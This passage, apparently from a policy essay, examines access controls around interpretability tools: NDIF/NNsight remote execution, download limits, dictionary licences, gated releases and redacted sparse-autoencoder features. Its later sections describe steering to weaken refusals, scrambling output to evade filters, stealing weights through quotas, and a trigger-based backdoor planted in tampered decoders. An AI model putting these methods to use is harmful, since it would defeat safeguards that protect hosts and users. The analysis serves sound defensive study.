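2. The user's graph selects neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 at the last token and sets them to 10.
3. A setter returns the changed vector to the model, which multiplies it by the matrix and runs the remaining layers.
4. Another getter takes the model's final output, and an instruction called "save" marks it for return to the user.

In the notation of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the model has values V and operations A, and the user's graph has values V′ and operations A′. The getters G and setters S are then sets of links:

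G ⊆ V × A′

S ⊆ V′ × A

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a user can't insert the output of layer 20 into layer 16 during the same run, because layer 20's output depends on layer 16's. The user has to run the model once to get the value and a second time to insert it.

### What travels to the server and back

The user's computer never needs the model's weights. NNsight downloads the model's configuration and builds a placeholder with the right layers and dimensions but no weights, so the user can refer to layer 16 as if the model were loaded.

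When the code block ends, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which queues it for the chosen model. NDIF splits very large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, into shards on different graphics cards. The first shard passes the whole graph to the others, and each shard computes with its own slice of the weights. The first shard then collects the results and stores the saved values for the user's computer to download.

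In the example, the user downloads the model's scores for every possible next token, more than 100,000 numbers for each position in the prompt, and finds the highest one on their own computer. A user who only wants the word can find the highest score on the server and download a single number. The NNsight guide for AI coding agents includes a remote example of this, in which the model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

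### How later versions changed the design

NNsight used to record a graph. According to the guide, it now extracts the user's code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code reads a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer, then receives the actual numbers and can change them before the model continues. Reading and writing values still serve as getters and setters, but the user's code is now an ordinary Python program.

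This makes some experiments easier to write. A user can inspect a value in layer 0 and use a normal "if" statement to decide whether to change layer 11. The order of the code matters more, though. If a user asks for layer 5 and then layer 2, the program gets stuck or fails, because the model has already passed layer 2.

In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed NNsight to send functions to the server as source code instead of compiled bytecode, which can break when the user and the server have different versions of Python. Users can also send their own modules with a request. The NNsight package page for version 0.8.4, published on 23 November 2026, still describes the newer design, in which users write ordinary Python and NNsight runs it interleaved with the model.

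Saved values are also no longer the only data NDIF returns. If the user's code prints something on the server, the output comes back as a log message. The January version can also pause a remote experiment and run part of it on the user's computer, which probably involves sending that computer some intermediate values. Anyone who wanted to limit how much data left the server would have to account for these channels too.

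### What the controls protect

NDIF keeps one copy of each model in memory and lets many people use it. If one user could change the weights, everyone else's results would be wrong from then on, and they might not notice. NDIF therefore blocks direct access to the weights. Users can usually get the same effect as a weight change within their own run by changing activations. For example, to see how Llama behaves without a neuron, they can set that neuron to zero each time the model computes it.

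The server also accepts only whitelisted operations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present both measures as ways to keep users' experiments separate. They also say NDIF authorises and tracks each person's use to share computing time fairly.

Users also need an account. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded computers are for education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They register through CILogin, which lets them sign in with their university accounts. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for another research tool called lmprobe, describes access as restricted to users based in the US, which would exclude a researcher abroad with an American co-author. NDIF's own description is probably more reliable.

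These controls do different amounts for other users, for the weights and for the public:

| Control | Other users' experiments | The weights | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct access to parameters | Keeps one user's edits out of another's results | Blocks the simplest way to copy them | No effect |
| List of permitted operations | Keeps experiments from interfering | Should block code that reads the model's files | No effect on what the model writes |
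| Tracked use | Shares computing time | Could reveal unusually large downloads | Could help to trace abuse, if someone checks |
| Accounts | Lets NDIF exclude a disruptive user | Makes false identities harder to create | Little effect, since others can download the same models |

Blocking direct access doesn't fully protect the weights, because NNsight lets users run parts of a model on inputs of their choice. The package page shows how to send an activation from a middle layer directly to the model's last matrix, a common way to see the model's tentative prediction of the next word. With suitable inputs, a user could recover that matrix column by column, as in the earlier example of reconstructing a layer. Nobody needs to do this with Llama, since Meta offers the weights for download, but it would be a concern for a company hosting a secret model.

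NDIF can't use its list of permitted operations to separate harmful steering from harmless steering, because adding a vector for scam emails uses the same operation as adding one for cats. To block only the harmful kind, NDIF would have to check what the vector does or what the model writes afterwards.

### Garçon and Petals

By 2021, Anthropic had built a remote system called Garçon for its own researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name it as one of the two closest predecessors of NDIF. Garçon lets researchers attach any code to a model on a remote cluster. Because that code could interfere with someone else's work, each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. Separate copies are expensive, but a company may accept the cost when all the users are its employees.

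The intervention graph was meant to avoid this problem, because a server can check a graph one operation at a time and block any operation that isn't on the approved list. A Python program is harder to check, since it can import other software and build new commands as it runs. NNsight's newer design therefore brings NDIF closer to Garçon. The technical guide's contents list from January 2026 includes an entry for a "Python Module Whitelist" under NDIF's remote execution, so the server apparently still restricts what users' programs can load. How well that separates users depends on details of the server that matter much more now than they did with graphs.

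Petals, the other predecessor, spreads a model across volunteers' computers. Each computer holds some of the layers, and activations pass from one to the next. To change an activation, a user receives it, edits it on their own computer and sends it back. Users' code never runs on anyone else's computer, so it can't interfere with other experiments. But Petals can't keep a model's weights secret, because the volunteers hold them.

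Sending activations back and forth also takes time. In a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, each token's activation has 8,192 entries of two bytes. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, one layer's activations take up

8,192 × 2 × 32 × 20 ≈ 10.5 million bytes

or 10.5 MB. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in the comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this takes about 0.17 seconds in each direction. NDIF can edit the activations on the server and return one score per prompt, which comes to 128 bytes at four bytes each. In their tests, the two systems were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

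### When remote execution saves time

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with running the same experiments on a computing node of their own. The task was activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the answer changes. Times are in seconds:

| Model | Set-up, own node | Set-up, NDIF | Run, own node | Run, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
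| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves set-up time because it has already loaded the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This is true only if runtime includes loading the model, because in their detailed measurements NDIF took longer to run the experiment itself at every model size.

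For a single experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF needs about 3 seconds in total and the researchers' own node about 46. Someone who keeps the model loaded on their own node gains 0.377 seconds on every later run, and catches up after

(43.617 − 0.695) / (2.369 − 1.992) ≈ 114 runs

A large study could easily need more than that. But the comparison applies only to researchers who already have a suitable node, and most potential NDIF users don't have one.

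Waiting for other users can add much more than 0.377 seconds. The team simulated between 1 and 100 people sending small requests to Llama 3.1 8B at the same time. The server handled the requests one after another, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. The team planned to process several users' requests in a single run of the model, which would shorten the wait but make it more important to keep users' experiments separate.

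### Bau's middle way

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), published in July 2024, David Bau, who leads NDIF, also proposed the system as a compromise between closed and open models. He saw serious problems with both. Outsiders can't examine the internals of a closed model, so only a few companies learn how the most capable systems work. An open model allows this research, but its developer can't withdraw it after release. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children. Its developer could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

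Under Bau's proposal, researchers could read activations, compute gradients, change the model's behaviour and fine-tune it without having the weights. If someone discovered a dangerous use, the host could update the model for everyone or stop offering it. Companies could host their own models or use a neutral organisation. Bau thought neutral hosts would also appeal to people who build applications, because they don't want to give their training data to a model developer that might compete with them.

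Bau expected closed-model developers to worry about theft, and suggested limiting how much data users could download. Most interpretability results are small, so a researcher can do the heavy computation on the server and download only a table or a graph. If the limit is low enough compared with the model's size, a thief, who needs the whole model, would take months or years to download it even with every user's allowance combined, and an attentive host would notice.

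### How long would a theft take?

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

Bau doesn't give a figure for the limit. If it were 1 GB a day for the whole service, copying the model would take 810 days, or about two years and three months. The thief would have to use the entire allowance every day, and other researchers would complain that they couldn't download their results. A thief who took only a tenth of the allowance to avoid notice would need 22 years.

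If the limit applied to each account instead, a group with 100 accounts could take 100 GB a day and finish in just over eight days. A per-account limit needs good identity checks. Even these wouldn't stop real researchers from working together or a thief from stealing their passwords.

A thief could also compress the weights before downloading them. At four bits per parameter, the precision that DeLeeuw and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 203 GB. A thief with the whole service's allowance could copy that in under seven months. The copy would be somewhat worse than the original, but probably good enough for most purposes. To keep the same protection, the host would have to lower the limit to about 250 MB a day.

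The limit of 1 GB a day also protects small models less than large ones. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the limit would delay a thief by only 16 days, or four with compression. Bau proposed the measure specifically for very large models.

The limit covers only data that leaves through the research service, so it doesn't stop an employee from copying the files or a hacker from breaking into the server. Opening a model to outside researchers could make a break-in easier, because the host has to run their programs. If a neutral organisation also held the weights, thieves would have another place to attack.

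### What the limit would cost researchers

Downloading activations would quickly use up an allowance of 1 GB a day. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 16,384 bytes per token, so the limit would allow about 61,000 tokens a day. Neuronpedia ran 1.28 million tokens to find examples for Goodfire's dictionary. That layer's activations for all of them would take up 21 GB, or three weeks of the whole service's allowance. Goodfire's finished dictionary, at 4.3 GB, would take more than four days to download.

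Researchers could avoid most of these downloads by working on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code that trains a small network on the activations of Llama 3.1 405B without sending the activations to the user. A dictionary could stay on the server in the same way, where users could add its vectors to the model. But they would then depend on the host to store the dictionary, and would lose it if the host closed the service.

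A strict limit would still make some research harder. People often explore a dataset before they know what to look for, but they'd have to choose their summaries in advance. Anyone checking the published result later would also need the host to keep the underlying activations or run the experiment again.

### A harmful answer is a small download

Download limits do much less to prevent misuse. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 KB, so a 1 GB allowance fits more than 160,000 of them. A user could build a steering vector on the server from example texts, add it to the model's activations and save only the reply. The host would see a tiny download, and none of the weights would leave the server.

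With a closed model, this would give users far more freedom than Anthropic's steering offer, because NNsight users can add any vector. If Bau's system hosted Claude, someone without a copy of the model could try to weaken its refusals with the same methods that work on open models.

The host could screen the model's replies, as Goodfire did on Ember, but a user's program could scramble the text before saving it, and a filter on the saved values would miss it. The host would have to check the text as the model generated it, before the user's code could change it. A strict filter would also block some research on refusals. It would probably be more practical to give broad access only to vetted researchers and keep records of their experiments.

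Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that more transparency "may also enable abuse of large models", for example by helping people exploit weaknesses, and they urge users to deploy and monitor the tools responsibly. NDIF itself adds little risk because its models are already public. The service mainly adds free computing power, which could help someone who has no suitable hardware, but that person could also rent an ordinary server without needing a university account.

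### Taking a model back

Bau's point about withdrawing models also applies mainly to closed ones. If NDIF stopped offering Llama 3.1 405B, everyone who had downloaded it would still have it. Bau acknowledged that academics could in theory study such models without NDIF, and described the NSF service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions. So far, NDIF has tested whether many researchers can share a model, but not whether the arrangement keeps a valuable model safe.

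The host of a closed model could withdraw access, which would be a clear advantage over releasing the weights. But withdrawing access would leave researchers with the same problem Ember's users had when Goodfire shut down its API. Even if access continued, a researcher who repeated an experiment after an automatic update to fix a safety flaw might get a different result and not know why. Keeping the old version available to a few approved groups would help, but the host would then have to protect a model it already considered unsafe.

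NDIF's current users are in a better position because their research doesn't depend on NDIF. The server software is public, and NDIF provides installation instructions, so anyone with suitable hardware can run their own version and choose its models, users and permitted operations. This also makes NDIF's controls easy to avoid when the model is open. With a secret model, publishing the software would weaken the controls less, because a copy of the server can't run the model without its weights.

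### Has a closed-model developer adopted it?

No closed-model developer seems to have opened a model to outsiders through NDIF or NNsight. In 2024 Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called the lack of access to models like GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, and encouraged companies to adopt their approach. On its website, NDIF still contrasts its service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users can't see or change any internal computations. NDIF lists one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI had already released its weights.

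A company could use the public code internally without telling anyone, but giving outsiders access to a model through it would reveal more than companies usually disclose. NNsight's placeholder shows users how many layers a model has and how large they are, whereas Anthropic kept even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret. A developer could offer a version that hides the real structure, but this would make it harder for researchers to say where in the model they had found something.

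The company would also have to accept research it didn't choose. Anthropic could limit outsiders to repeating its own tests with the 29 features from the October 2024 bias study, but Bau's proposal would let them look for problems that Anthropic hadn't considered. This is the idea's main scientific attraction, and it may also be why no developer has volunteered.

### NDIF in 2026

By 2026, NDIF was working as a way to share computing power. API keys were free, and NDIF's *Get Started* listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 among the available models. The home page, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also listed gpt-oss-20b and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users could ask the service to load other models, including checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. A web app called Workbench let people run experiments without writing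 code.

On the same page, NDIF reported more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations. Neither number measures how many people ran experiments on its servers, since researchers can also run NNsight on their own machines and cite it. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists NDIF as a project of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives US researchers access to computing power.

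The US affiliation rule probably affects researchers more than any technical control does. A student in Nairobi can legally download NNsight and Llama 3.1 405B, but can't use NDIF's computers without an American institution or collaborator. NDIF gives no safety reason for this, and the obvious explanation is that American taxpayers fund the machines. The rule excludes many people who have no hardware of their own and would benefit most from a free service.

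Researchers with access to NDIF can take their work elsewhere more easily than Ember's users could. To run an experiment on NDIF, the user adds "remote=True" to the code. If the service closed, a researcher with enough graphics cards could download the model, delete that argument and run nearly the same program.

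## Licences, download forms and conference checklists: restrictions that rest on a promise

Researchers who move an experiment from NDIF to their own machines no longer have a host that can block an operation or close an account. The only restrictions left are rules they have agreed to follow. For a published dictionary, these rules usually come from a licence. A publisher can also require people to accept terms before downloading, and at least one major conference asks authors what precautions they took when releasing risky files.

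### What four publishers forbid

According to Goodfire's model card, anyone who uses its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B agrees to Meta's licence for the model. That licence, the *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, requires users to obey the law, including trade rules, and to follow a separate Acceptable Use Policy. Goodfire lists steering as one of the dictionary's purposes, so whether someone breaches the licence would depend on what they steer the model to do.

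Other publishers set hardly any conditions. The landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, lists the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets people share and alter the material, even commercially, if they credit the creator and mark their changes. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) uses Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive software licence. Neither licence restricts steering or harmful content. But steering also requires the model itself, and its developer may have stricter terms.

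Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, was much stricter in 2026 with Qwen-Scope, a collection of dictionaries for seven of its models. In a note headed "Caution", Qwen forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything other than scientific research. It also bans using them to make and spread harmful information, such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Violators lose their authorisation automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on what the note means. The licence is in another file. It may be the same as an Alibaba Cloud agreement for Qwen models that requires a separate licence for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users.

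| Dictionaries | Terms | Steering | Harmful content | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, for Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 licence | Listed as a purpose | Depends on Meta's Acceptable Use Policy | Mainly Meta |
| Google, for Gemma 3 | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | No restriction | No restriction | Google, if someone omits the credit |
| Qwen, for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Qwen licence and a caution note | Promoted, but banned for some purposes | Banned | Alibaba |
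| Kroonen AI, for Qwen 3.5 9B | Apache 2.0 | No restriction | No restriction | Kroonen AI, if someone removes its notices |

### How far Qwen's ban reaches

Some of the uses Alibaba advertises for Qwen-Scope are hard to reconcile with the ban. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud promotes controlling a model's features to change the language or style of its replies. A company that did this in a customer-service chatbot would be altering the model for a purpose other than scientific research. Alibaba presumably wouldn't object, but Qwen doesn't say when a change of style becomes interference with capabilities.

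Alibaba Cloud also recommends using features for toxic text to build a classifier, then generating new toxic examples for the features that the existing data rarely activates. It reports that this made training data about 15 times more efficient. The generated examples could easily include content that Qwen lists as harmful. The ban applies to people who "fabricate, generate, and disseminate" such content, so a team that kept its examples private might be safe if a court read "and" to mean that the ban covers only people who do all three.

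The classifier also shows that Alibaba kept features for toxic text, at least in the dictionaries it used for this work, whereas Goodfire removed such features from its files. If the released Qwen-Scope files match those dictionaries, a researcher can study toxic features without requesting a fuller version, but has to work out whether the study is allowed.

### Finding out about a breach

Like Goodfire, Alibaba can't control a file once someone has downloaded it. If Qwen terminates a user's authorisation, the dictionary on their computer still works. If a harmful text appeared online, it would be hard to prove that steering produced it, since an ordinary prompt might have done the same, and harder still to show which dictionary the vector came from. Anthropic also banned harmful uses in its steering trial, but it could monitor requests and cut off users. Even Neuronpedia, whose terms are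 much looser, can ban a user from its site.

Licence terms probably influence companies and universities the most, because they have lawyers who read the terms and money to lose in a lawsuit. Vague terms can therefore deter careful users more than malicious ones. A university might tell a researcher to avoid Qwen-Scope for a study of violent speech, since the project's owner could later decide that the study broke the rules. Someone who wanted to produce abusive text would be unlikely to care, and could also use Kroonen AI's dictionary, which covers a model from the same family and took about four hours to make on one consumer graphics card.

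It is also uncertain whether copyright protects a table of numbers that a program has learned. If it doesn't, the publisher has to rely on contract law and show that the user accepted the terms. That is easier if the user had to click a button before downloading the file.

### Gated downloads

Hugging Face lets publishers add a download form to a repository, which makes the repository "gated". A visitor has to log in, agree to share their username and email address with the publisher, and answer any extra questions the publisher has added. The publisher can approve everyone automatically or review each request. It can withdraw approval later, but this prevents only further downloads.

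The Hugging Face page *Experimental Checkpoints* offers unfinished versions of a Qwen3 8B model that have had no safety training. The publisher limits them to isolated research, and users accept all liability for running them when they request access. A gate makes more sense for these models than for a dictionary, because the models can write harmful text by themselves.

Goodfire did not gate its published dictionaries. It could have left the redacted files open to everyone and put complete versions in a gated repository, where its staff would review each request. Researchers already had to email Goodfire for the removed features, so the company would have decided who got them either way. But with a form, applicants would have seen what Goodfire wanted to know about them, and the company would have had an orderly record of who had the complete files.

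A publisher that gates its files learns something about who is downloading them, even if approval is automatic. A copy of Qwen's page for one of the smaller Qwen-Scope dictionaries lists 168 downloads in the previous month, a figure that doesn't identify anyone. If the repository had a gate, Qwen would also have a list of accounts and email addresses, which it could use to warn people about a faulty file. Automatic approval would stop hardly anyone who wanted to misuse the dictionary, because they could sign up with a throwaway address. Reviewing requests by hand would stop more of them, but it takes staff time and delays people who only want to check a published result.

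A gate also covers only one place where people can get the material. GitCode, another site for sharing code and models, has its own copy of a Qwen-Scope page. The Hugging Face account fnlp publishes Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and links to Neuronpedia, where people can explore the features. If a publisher gated its files but let a public explorer offer the same vectors, people could get them without seeing the form.

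### What authors tell NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a "high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. Authors answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk. For high-risk releases, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters in its guidelines, and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

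Four papers about SAEs from 2025 and 2026 cover quite different subjects. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a few extremely large activations can distort the usual measures of a dictionary's quality. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, represented each concept with a group of vectors instead of one. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched features of image models with brain scans. All four teams answered "N/A":

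| Authors | What they release | Reason for "N/A" |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Code, with dictionaries to follow | No meaningful risk of misuse |
| Delisle and Tan | Dictionaries and code | No high-risk models or data |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | Code and documentation | The model is not at high risk of misuse |
| Mao and colleagues | No new assets | No such risks |

Four papers are a very small sample, and nobody picked them at random. Even if they were random, and only 70% of all SAE papers answered "N/A", four in a row would still happen fairly often:

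0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

or about one time in four. The answer from Mao and colleagues also says little about dictionaries, because a paper that releases nothing has nothing to safeguard.

The other three teams may have considered the risk and judged it negligible, because anyone could already download the models they worked with. The question also covers only high risks, so a team could answer "N/A" even if its dictionary made misuse slightly easier.

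Korznikov and colleagues also have results that support their answer, although they don't use them for this purpose. They trained dictionaries in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.73 on a test of making targeted changes to what a model says about a subject, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. If a partly random dictionary can edit a model just as well, publishing a fully trained one may not give people much new power over the model. The test only covered ordinary facts, however, so the result might not apply to harmful behaviour.

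The same six researchers also wrote *The Rogue Scalpel*, a 2026 workshop paper on how steering can compromise a model's safety. According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that even apparently harmless directions, including some from SAEs, can weaken a model's safeguards. This seems to conflict with the claim that dictionaries pose no meaningful risk, but the researchers could believe both that steering is dangerous and that their files add little to the danger. If many harmless-looking directions weaken safeguards, attackers have plenty of alternatives to a published dictionary, and removing the features with alarming labels wouldn't help much either. The researchers don't make this argument in their checklist.

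Authors may also answer out of habit. Each team answered in one sentence, and none of them compared what a user could do with the dictionary and without it. Dalili and Mahdavi mostly repeated the wording of the question. Delisle and Tan studied models as large as Llama 3.1 70B and acknowledged elsewhere in the checklist that they had not discussed their work's possible effects on society. However, they answered "No" to three questions where that made the paper look less complete, so they were evidently not just choosing the most convenient answers.

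The authors are probably right that their releases add little risk, but their answers are poor evidence for it. NeurIPS could learn more by asking what a file lets people do that they couldn't already do with the public model. Authors could report how often the model gives harmful replies to ordinary jailbreak prompts, and how often it does so when someone uses the dictionary.

### Tampered dictionary files

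Another reason to control how dictionaries circulate, even those with no harmful features, is that someone could alter one and pass it off as the original. Ahlers and colleagues showed that an altered dictionary can change what a model writes without changing the model's weights. When they tested this on three open-weight models, the models often added a harmless line of code that nobody had asked for, which prints "Hello World", to the programs they wrote.

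The change affected only the decoder, which turns feature values back into an activation. The encoder stayed the same, so any given activation still produced the same features at the same strengths. A user who looked only at those features would see nothing wrong. Some of the usual quality measures also changed very little.

Ahlers and colleagues also tried to make the models add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. This worked on at least 95% of the tasks at each of the first ten layers of Gemma 3 4B, and on 98.6% at the best of those layers. Results varied widely at the later layers and in the other two models, and the median success rate across all layers was between 9% and 14% for each model. But an attacker can choose the layer, so the best result matters more than the median.

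The danger depends on how people use the dictionary. Ahlers and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, so any change to the decoder directly affected the next layer's input. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (3, 1) and the reconstruction was (2.6, 0.8). If someone tampers with the decoder's offset so that it adds (0, 1), the reconstruction becomes (2.6, 1.8). A user who passes on only the reconstruction then sends the altered numbers to the rest of the model.

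A user who keeps the error term is safe from this. The error is now (3, 1) − (2.6, 1.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and adding it back gives

(2.6, 1.8) + (0.4, −0.8) = (3, 1)

which is the original activation. The tampering cancels out as long as the user doesn't steer. If they do, an altered feature vector could still push the model in a different direction from the one its label describes.

Ahlers and colleagues suggest that publishers provide cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and details of how they trained each dictionary. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. If the hash is on the same page as the download, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A signature is harder to fake because it requires the publisher's private key. Neither measure helps if the publisher is the attacker. Users could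 then compare the model's answers with and without the dictionary on a wide range of prompts, though they might miss a change that appears only under certain conditions. Ahlers and colleagues did not test any of these defences.

Redaction could make this problem worse. If a stranger offered a "complete" version of Goodfire's dictionary with the toxic features restored, its hash wouldn't match the published file's hash even if the copy were genuine, because the two files would differ. Goodfire could solve this by also publishing a hash of the complete dictionary, which would let researchers check a copy without giving anyone the removed features.

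## When the weights are public: what it takes to replace what was withheld

A stranger's "complete" dictionary is worth the risk only to someone who has no better way to replace the missing features, and with an open model there usually is a better way. How much a restriction achieves depends on whether a substitute for what was withheld is already public and how hard it is to make one. This holds when someone has the weights and lacks only the labels, a steering service, the computing power to run the model, or some or all of the dictionary. It doesn't apply to closed models, because a feature number from Claude is useless to someone who doesn't have the model.

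### Other dictionaries for the same model

When Goodfire published its redacted dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025, people could already download an alternative. More than ten weeks earlier, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, had presented 256 dictionaries for the same model. They trained two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, at four positions in each of the model's 32 layers:

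32 × 4 × 2 = 256

Goodfire's file covers only layer 19. He and colleagues don't mention removing any features by topic.

He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the base version of Llama, which has not had the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. To test whether the dictionaries also suited the chat version, they ran that version on real chat histories. At layer 15, replacing the activations with a reconstruction raised the base model's prediction error by 0.162 and the chat model's by only 0.090. They point out that the difference may only mean that reconstruction errors affect predictions less on chat text. But they saw no significant loss except with the dictionaries for the last layer, so someone with the chat model can use nearly the whole set.

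Some of these features cover subjects that a topic filter might remove. He and colleagues started from a feature for harmful historical events and looked up its nearest neighbours in three dictionaries. They found a cluster of 36 features, with labels such as "Holocaust", "September 11 attacks" and "Violent incidents or attacks". Goodfire never listed the features it removed, so outsiders can't check how many have a counterpart in this cluster.

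The match is probably poor for some kinds of material. He et al. trained on web pages, books, code and scientific papers, whereas Goodfire traced most of its harmful features to real conversations with chatbots. A dictionary trained on books may have a good feature for massacres but a weak one for a user asking a chatbot to describe one. Google came closer to Goodfire's method with Gemma 3. It tuned the chat versions of its dictionaries partly on user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Goodfire had also used, and had Gemma write the replies.

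Parallel dictionaries have since become common. This table combines the releases that Neuronpedia listed in November 2026 with those on the publishers' own pages:

| Open model | Who has published dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire (redacted), He and colleagues, EleutherAI |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire (redacted) |
| Gemma 3 | Google |
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin |
| Qwen3 | Qwen, Adam Karvonen |
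| Qwen3.5 | Qwen, David Chanin, Kroonen AI |
| gpt-oss-20b | Goodfire, Andy Arditi |
| Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI | David Chanin (7B), Bartosz Cywinski (32B) |

The Qwen team's release is the broadest of these, with 544 dictionaries. It includes at least two for every layer of seven models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Several of the other sets were each released under a single researcher's name.

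Substitutes can also appear quickly. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Arditi's dictionaries for it followed in September, according to Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B*. By late autumn Neuronpedia had pages and automatic labels for them, according to its *Fall Update*. Other researchers train dictionaries only as a step in another project. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained its own for six open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B, with 16,384 features each.

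Llama 3.3 70B is the exception. Neuronpedia's page for the model, *Llama3.3-70B-IT*, still listed only Goodfire's dictionary in November 2026, 22 months after the dictionary's release. Someone may have published another elsewhere, but *AuditBench* and the study of models that resist steering both used Goodfire's. Training a dictionary for a 70B model is evidently so much work that even well-equipped researchers prefer a redacted one. Researchers can also find steering directions without a dictionary, using methods that Google describes as much cheaper than training a full set of dictionaries.

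### What a new dictionary costs

The option that takes the most computing power and storage is training a dictionary for every layer. Google DeepMind (2024) did this for Gemma 2 in the first Gemma Scope. It used about 15% of the computing power that went into training the 9B model and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Few organisations have the resources to repeat either project.

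Replacing a single deleted feature takes only one dictionary at one suitable layer. Universities rarely have Google's storage, so He and colleagues designed their software to compute activations during training and discard them after use. With this method, one Nvidia A100 card is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas saving the activations first would take about 2 TB of disk space. The group doesn't report how long its training took, but Kroonen AI made its dictionary for a 9B model in about four hours on a consumer card.

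A rough replacement may need little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million, using four types of dictionary and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to those trained on 500 million at preserving the model's predictions, and at 25 million the gap nearly disappeared.

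For Llama 3.1 8B, each token's activation at one layer takes up 8,192 bytes. The full budget would produce

500 million × 8,192 bytes ≈ 4.1 TB

of activations, and the smallest about 41 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The saving in computing time is less clear, because the small runs threw away most of the activations after the model had already computed them.

The dictionaries also did about equally well when Ghosh and colleagues switched off the features for one category and checked whether the others stayed intact. On several other tests, more data sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them. Results were least predictable on a test of unlearning, in which the researchers suppressed the features for a subject and measured whether the model lost only its knowledge of that subject. None of these tests involved steering a model towards harmful text, so a dictionary trained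 on less data might still be unreliable for that.

### Would it contain the deleted feature?

A second dictionary may be just as good as the first and still lack the feature that a publisher removed. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared between two dictionaries if it has the same counterpart by encoder vector and by decoder vector, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both comparisons. Vectors in a high-dimensional space almost never have a cosine that high by chance. When He and colleagues placed 32,768 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the two most similar had a cosine of only 0.09.

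This test gave the 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B and a 42% overlap for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, making nine in all, and about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

That is far more than the 42% figure would suggest. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each of the other dictionaries, independently each time, the share missing from all eight would be

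(1 − 0.42)⁸ ≈ 0.013

or about 1%. So the features must differ greatly: some turn up in almost every run and others in hardly any. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split in GPT-2, where relatively few features were near the average of 75%.

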